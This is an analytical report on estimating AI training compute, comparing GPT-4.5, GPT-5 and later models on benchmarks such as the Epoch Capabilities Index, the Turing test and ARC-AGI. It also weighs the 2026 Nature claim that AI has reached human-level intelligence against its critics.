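If a developer publishes the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula 6ND gives the compute. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

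When only the hardware is public, the calculation is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × training time

Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of that peak. That gives a total between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25.

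If neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimate for Llama 3.1-405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0e24. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores also depend on how much computation they do at inference.

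Epoch AI's guide defines the confidence label "speculative" as accurate to within a factor of 31 and gives GPT-4 as an example, but the list of large models labels the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision". The stated basis for an estimate is therefore more informative than its label.

### GPT-4.5 and the tenfold step

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as its largest model and a test of what more pretraining could do. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives no compute figure, but its conclusion says "every new order of magnitude of compute" brings new capabilities. If that means GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it took about 2.1e26 FLOP, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4e25.

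The two figures are compatible, because an error of that size is within the range Epoch AI found for estimates from benchmark scores. These estimates are also too low when a model scores badly for its compute, as critics said GPT-4.5 did. The 6.4e25 figure therefore can't show whether the extra compute was worthwhile, and Epoch AI warns in its guide against using such estimates to study how compute affects scores. Estimating the compute from hardware details would not be easy either. According to Techzine, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once and made heavy use of low-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster, so an outsider would need to know how much of the run used it.

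OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o, its previous general-purpose model, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU, academic questions in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
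| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but o3-mini, which Epoch AI thinks probably took less than 1e25 FLOP to train, beat GPT-4.5 on science, mathematics and bug fixing. GPT-4.5's largest advantage over o3-mini was on SimpleQA, which mostly measures factual recall, and a model with more parameters can store more facts.

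These results are weak evidence of how GPT-4.5 compares with people, because OpenAI's table has no human scores. The freelance jobs offer the closest comparison, since companies had paid people to do them, and GPT-4.5 completed about a third. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of request. It later passed a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a person from a machine in conversation. This performance is far from matching experts across fields.

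The disappointment with GPT-4.5 had more to do with price and competition than with any failure to improve. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "giant" and "expensive", warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", and said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025), access at first required a $200-a-month subscription or a paid developer account, and OpenAI's own white paper did not class GPT-4.5 as a frontier model. OpenAI also told developers it might stop selling access to the model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

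The blogger tmychow makes a more favourable comparison in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of different sizes within eight months, so differences in their scores should come mainly from compute. Extending the trend of those scores with compute from GPT-4 to a model with ten times its compute predicts scores roughly equal to GPT-4.5's or slightly lower. This is good evidence that more pretraining still improved scores. But the calculation leaves out the two years of algorithmic progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. At about 3x a year, that progress should have been worth almost as much as the tenfold increase in compute, so a model that used both should have scored well above the trend.

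### Reasoning training and GPT-5

OpenAI had already begun selling a different kind of model in September 2024. Reasoning models such as o1 learn from problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass a set of tests. Before answering, the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning makes chains that end in correct answers more likely, and over many rounds the model gets better at breaking up problems, checking its work and trying another approach when one fails.

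The finished model also does this for its users, so its ability depends on how long it thinks at inference as well as on its pretraining and reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI had said GPT-4.5 would be its last model without a chain of thought.

Reasoning training also took very little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. If a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. With the new methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training could match a model's performance with roughly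 a tenth of the pretraining, which would reduce the total in this example from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold estimate is rough, rests on limited data, and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do better than GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. Each earlier whole-number version of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead applied as much reasoning training as it could to a smaller model. Doing the same with GPT-4.5 would have been slow and expensive, because reinforcement learning requires running the model over and over, and every experiment costs more with a larger model. Good training problems were also scarce, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

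Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop. It also isn't obvious whether a large model's compute should count towards the total for a smaller model trained on text the large one generated.

### Ability at similar compute

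The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which makes these models easier to compare. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's ECI to its expected score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 mini, at its medium thinking setting, at about 142. It solved 78% of the problems in a mock AIME competition and 19% of those in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

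Epoch AI published these values from data as of September 1, 2026:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3e24, plus reasoning training | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
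| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 to 2.1e26 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 139.1 | 136.4–140.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 | None given |

Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same estimated compute and came out seven months apart, yet they differ by almost 13 points. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 is slightly smaller, and it took OpenAI two years and three to ten times the compute. The compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is loose, ranging from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, but it is based on Anthropic's comments about cost, so it isn't circular in the way an estimate from test scores would be.

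DeepSeek's models allow a more direct comparison. The company built R1 by adding reasoning training to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 and about the same as Grok-3, whose estimated training compute is roughly 140 times V3's. Grok 4 scored about 8 points higher than Grok-3, even though their estimated training compute is almost equal.

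Small models have since caught up with the large ones of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, uses only 3 billion parameters for each token and has an ECI of 145.0, slightly above Claude Opus 4. Pretraining such a model on even 50 trillion tokens would take only 9e23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 1e26. Reinforcement learning would add to that, and larger models may have produced some of its training data. Still, a developer in 2026 could match Claude Opus 4 on these tests without a 1e26 FLOP run of its own.

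Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index may overstate the difference because many of its benchmarks test mathematics or programming, where software can check answers and reasoning training works best. GPT-4.5's large lead over o3-mini in factual recall suggests that the index gives less weight to some of the gains from scale.

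### Whether scale had stopped paying

Headlines in late 2024 announced the end of scaling, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 later seemed to confirm it. Transformer presents the opposing view that companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

There is good evidence of a chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024. At 4e14 useful FLOP/s per chip, a 90-day run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied about 320,000 H100s. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers, and according to Epoch AI most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments. A run of 1e26 FLOP would have needed only about 32,000 chips. The shortage therefore explains why OpenAI didn't train a model ten times larger, but not why its model near 1e26 got so little attention.

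The shortage also eased quickly. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs of 2.1e25 FLOP each in a month. At that rate, a single data centre could complete a 1e26 FLOP run in about a week.

xAI is a difficult case for anyone who blames the shortage alone. It had enough chips for a run of 5e26 FLOP, but Grok 4 only matched the ECI score of OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier, and GPT-5 overtook it within a month. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had made. If so, training methods mattered more than having several times as much compute.

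On balance, extra pretraining still improved models in 2025, but reasoning training improved them more for the same money. Epoch AI expected this advantage to shrink. By one estimate, reasoning compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling either one would then cost the same. A better test of scale would compare a small and a large model given the same data and the same amount of reasoning training per parameter. No developer appears to have published such a test near 1e26 FLOP.

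### The missing figures for 2026

No one appears to have published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists reports from November 4 to December 3, 2026 on chips, spending and capabilities, but none of them estimates the training compute of one of these models.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, was its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At the 4e14 FLOP/s assumed for an H100, 100,000 GPUs would pass 1e26 FLOP in 29 days, and OpenAI used newer, faster chips. The run therefore probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP, but its length and efficiency are unknown, so the total could be a little above that or more than ten times higher.

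This seriously weakens any claim that "a 1e26 run" has matched people, because supporting one requires a single model with both a reliable compute figure and a fair comparison with a stated group of people. The models with usable compute estimates date from 2025 or earlier, while the highest scores belong to models without them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5, nearly 20 points above Claude Opus 4, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from a larger run.

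Index scores don't measure how models compare with people either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

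## The 2026 claim in Nature that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claimed there was clear evidence that AI had already caught up with people. Nature had invited the article as a Comment, an opinion piece rather than a research paper. Its four authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen.

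A few months earlier, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had proposed scoring AI systems against a well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*, and GPT-5 got 57%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The two groups reached different answers about similar models mainly because Chen and colleagues excuse gaps in ability that Hendrycks and colleagues count against a system. Neither group tied its answer to an amount of training compute.

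### The argument

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they look for breadth and depth. This means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and performance in those areas that is good rather than just passable.

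The Nature article doesn't set an exact threshold for general intelligence, on the grounds that any threshold would be arbitrary. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news blog Daily Nous, quotes the article's examples of clear cases: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it beats people at arithmetic.

They then list four things that general intelligence does not require. A system can make mistakes, and it doesn't have to master every field, because no person does. It doesn't have to work like a human brain. It also doesn't have to outperform people, which would make it a superintelligence.

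Chen and colleagues next want to judge AI's intelligence the same way we judge other people's. We can't look inside people's heads to check that they understand us, so we judge by what they say and do, and become more confident as the evidence builds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for what we observe.

The 2026 Nature article sorts the evidence into three levels. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Hardly anyone makes these, so the article doesn't treat them as necessary for general intelligence. It concludes that the best language models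 have reached the first two levels.

This evidence comes from more than one model, which makes the case weaker than if one model had produced the results at every level. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test but was weak at competition mathematics, so the olympiad medals must have gone to other systems. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asked what counts as a single "LLM".

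### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, then decide which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article.) Each judge used a split screen to message one person and one AI system at the same time for up to five minutes.

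| AI system | Games | Games in which the judge chose the AI as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 254 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, with persona | 247 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, no persona | 123 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 125 | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person far more often than the 50% expected by chance, in both groups of participants. The test included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges weren't just guessing. They could usually tell ELIZA from a person, which makes the GPT-4.5 result more convincing.

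The persona made a large difference. Its instructions told the model to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words, and not to show wide knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen don't think the need for instructions matters much, because a developer could train a model to behave this way. That is a good answer if the question is whether the model can pass, but passing without showing wide knowledge provides no evidence of expert ability.

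The conversations were also short and casual, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's not knowing something was one of the better signs that the witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, not intelligence directly. The test does show that a model can stand in for a person in a brief chat without the other person noticing.

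The Turing test result has little to do with 1e26 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B took less than half that much compute to train, and judges couldn't reliably tell it from a person when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Without those instructions, it did about as well as GPT-4.5, which probably took more compute. GPT-4o was tested only without the persona, so it would be unfair to compare its 21% with the 73% that GPT-4.5 scored with the persona.

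A year earlier, GPT-4 had fooled judges in an easier version of the test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to either a person or a machine, so they could not compare the two. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they recognised real people as human only 67% of the time.

### Objections and replies

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. The strong form of this objection implies that they will fail on any truly new problem. Olympiad results are good evidence against that, because the organisers write new problems. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, reported in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, is also good evidence against it.

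A weaker form of the argument is that models get worse as problems look less like their training data. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate with key information missing but became unstable after small changes. A model that gets the right answer without the information it needs is probably not reasoning as a doctor would.

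One commenter on Leiter Reports thought that models only fill in between known examples, but added that most human work, including science, does the same. Another pointed out that nobody can clearly say what lies outside a training set that includes much of the internet. The strong objection therefore fails, and the weaker one concerns how much performance drops and on which tasks.

Models also state false things with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. Their reply shows that a system can make mistakes and still be intelligent, but it doesn't address the kind of mistakes models make. A commenter on Daily Nous noted that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers might be wrong, while a model's errors are much harder to predict.

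Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. People and models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to answer confidently anyway. Knowing when you might be wrong is a cognitive ability, so a weakness in it counts against the claim that models match people. The weakness also adds to the cost of using models, because someone has to check all their work.

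Chen and colleagues give a stronger answer to the objection that intelligence needs a body. They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that paralysis didn't make the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave movement and touch out of their scoring.

Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought this missed the point, because a body matters for the feedback it provides about the world. This claim about learning can be tested. A commenter on Leiter Reports gave an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The drawings were good, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter blamed the way developers had added vision to language models and expected the models to pass this test within one to three years.

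The reply about learning is less convincing. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models need far more examples than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of chess, but learning new things is itself one of the tasks people do. Someone who needs ten years to learn each game would lose to most people at a newly invented one.

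Models can learn some new patterns quickly from examples in a conversation, but they ordinarily can't keep what they have learned. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and said that people with such problems can still be generally intelligent.

He is probably right, but that doesn't make a model human-level by the definition Chen and colleagues started with. A person who can't form new memories may reason and talk well, yet couldn't learn a new job, follow a three-week trial or get to know a client. Tasks like these are a large part of the cognitive tasks people do.

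A more general problem with defending AI one gap at a time is that the gaps add up. Some intelligent people lack one of the abilities that AI lacks. Hawking couldn't move, people with amnesia can't retain new memories, and everyone makes confident mistakes. But a system with all of these gaps at once could do far fewer human tasks than any of these people.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what intelligence is from how we could tell that something has it, and accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they need to prove. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave an example on Daily Nous that shows why the distinction matters. If a giant table stored a good reply to every message anyone could type, it could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

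The example shows that good behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because no real model could be such a table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 1e100 possible 20-token messages, while a model has perhaps 1e12 parameters. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impossibly large, but replies that language models prove a much smaller system can give good answers without being intelligent. This assumes that language models aren't intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

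His other, stronger argument is that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including how a system came to exist. If a woman passes a law exam, we can also expect her to remember next week that she took it, because we know a lot about how abilities go together in people. Psychologists have studied this for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored their work on general intelligence. With a model, each ability needs its own test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, which makes a single scale misleading.

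In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind works, so we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, and he thinks this explains the models' behaviour without invoking intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

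This test is too strict. People would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained everything the brain does, yet they would be no less intelligent. Token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because it describes what pretraining rewards but not how a model's parameters produce a correct proof. He is right that people and models are not equally mysterious, but knowing how someone built a system doesn't settle what it can do.

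### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
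|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
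| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The method is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system on the tasks using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders could give the same system different scores.

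A system needs to master every area to reach 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is a higher standard than having a college degree. An ordinary graduate could therefore score below 100%, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a person's name from yesterday, the plot of a film from last weekend, and a new way of formatting accounts that the team agreed on this week. Developers work around this by putting more text into the context window, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails when a task builds on days or weeks of experience.

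Adding up the points can hide how serious this gap is, because a system could score 90% and still be badly limited by its lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent at all, however fast it is.

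*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a stricter kind of average, the geometric mean. GPT-5 scores 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory, for an ordinary average of about 44%. A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so one very low score pulls the whole result down. The published result is 1.9%, which is above zero only because the calculation replaces the 0% with a tiny positive number. Across all ten abilities, GPT-5 would score 57% with an ordinary average and zero with an unadjusted geometric mean, because the two differ in how much a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

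Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have published no newer scores. Their project website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% doesn't measure the models of late 2026. The rise from 27% to 57% also can't show how much extra training compute raises scores, because GPT-5 had reasoning training as well.

### Why the answers differ

Most of the evidence Chen and colleagues use involves knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40 (90%) on the four abilities in the table that cover these areas, and 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six. AI will therefore seem roughly human-level to someone who looks mainly at the first four abilities, but far from it to someone who requires all ten. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the Nature article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

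Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes a reasonable argument for the more generous answer. It compares today's models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. The comparison supports calling the models general, since a system can be general before it is good at everything. "Human-level" is a stronger claim because it also covers how well they perform.

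Some of the disagreement is only about definitions, and no experiment can decide which one to use. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals, but they say a system that only answers questions, like the Oracle of Delphi, could still be intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which is based on achieving goals in many different environments. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI to make it easier to reach.

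A commenter on Leiter Reports wanted to compare people with machines that use the same amount of energy and space, and likened current claims to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we had achieved flight. This is a fair point about efficiency, but needing more energy to solve a problem doesn't change whether a system can solve it.

Other disagreements are about evidence, including how much models' performance drops on unfamiliar problems and how well they recognise their own mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic studies, one of which predicts that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Economic studies are weaker evidence about intelligence, because companies can be slow to adopt a capable system or find it too expensive. Two of the cited studies on jobs are also from 2023, before the models in dispute existed.

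The disagreement about memory is partly over how much it should count, which is a matter of definition, and partly over how well saved notes can replace it, which researchers can measure. The consultancy Forrester argued in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was a "barely competent" AGI by its own criteria. It credited the model with learning during a test and writing its own tools, but noted that "the learning dies with the run". This is an opinion rather than a measurement. It would be more useful to test a 2026 model on the memory tasks from Hendrycks and colleagues, with and without software that saves notes between sessions.

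## ARC-AGI: human scores, test settings and the price of a task

Critics of the Nature article expected models to do worse on problems unlike their training data. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with such problems. He published the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more. The foundation pays members of the public to take its tests and publishes the cost of AI runs, so its results can be used to compare people and AI systems on price as well as ability.

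### Puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test taker sees usually two to five solved examples, each showing an input grid and the correct output, and has to work out the rule from them and draw the output for a new input. AI systems get two attempts.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle whose input contains a framed rectangle with holes and some coloured shapes. To solve it, you discard everything outside the frame, resize each coloured shape, and put it into the hole with the same outline. Each step is easy, but you have to discover all of them from a few examples, and the reason for resizing is clear only once you notice the holes. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one rule, such as "objects fall down".

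ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys, and in some games can click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. This resembles learning a new job more than an exam does, but each game takes minutes and doesn't test whether the player remembers anything the next day.

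The scoring compares how many actions the AI and people need to complete each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count, so a system can think as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

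### What the human scores measure

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. It means that at least two people solved each puzzle or game, which is very different from an average score:

| Test | Average person | Share that at least two people solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60% with two attempts | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% to 75%, depending on the count | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 48% on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate | 100% |

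Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, ARC Prize published nothing else about them, and they were probably not typical. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 946 online workers for the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with about ten people trying each one. On average, they solved 47.8% at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. A third of the workers solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter dropped out early, so the true average for two attempts could be from 52% to 65%.

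In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) listed an average human score of 64.2% beside the results of AI systems. That average is for three attempts, but the AI systems had two, so the human average for two attempts, 60.2%, is the fairer comparison.

The 100% human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 comes from 407 people who took the test in person. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved at least part of it within two attempts, so the 100% follows from how it chose the puzzles. Participants solved 62% of everything they tried, including puzzles that were later dropped. On the puzzles that were kept, their success rate was 66% averaged over attempts and 75% averaged over puzzles.

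ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar rule. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 people tested 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each one, and a game qualified if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only people who completed that level.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, because the paper explains the rule openly and a test of this kind needs games that people can finish. But the 100% really does hide a lot of failure. Suppose three of ten players finish a five-level game at the baseline pace and the other seven stop after level three. Level five is worth five times as much as level one, so the seven get 40% each and the group averages 58%, yet the game counts as fully solvable by humans.

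The 48% estimate comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used the foundation's own logs. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because players lose so many points by not finishing. The average is probably lower on the private games, which are harder. Newer human data won't establish the human average if it also leaves out failures. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), for example, analyses 144 playthroughs of the public games, but includes only completed ones by people who had already beaten a practice game.

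### Nearly two years of rising scores

More pretraining did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that language models grew more than 10,000-fold in scale between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed at around 34%. GPT-4.5, whose training compute was probably near 1e26 FLOP, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. The much smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored about 35% on ARC-AGI-1.

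In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.5% with far more computation per puzzle. Both scores are above the average person's and below those of the two early testers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this training, but the online workers had only a short tutorial.

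The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. In May 2025 it scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise. Beating the average person on one set of puzzles therefore poorly predicted performance on a harder set in the same format.

Models then caught up on ARC-AGI-2 within 14 months. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It used a model with 4 billion parameters, about 1/230 the size of a dense model that makes good use of 1e26 FLOP. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol got a verified 92.5%. The 92.5% is well above every estimate of the average person's score and just below the 95% that ARC Prize had expected from a smart person with no training.

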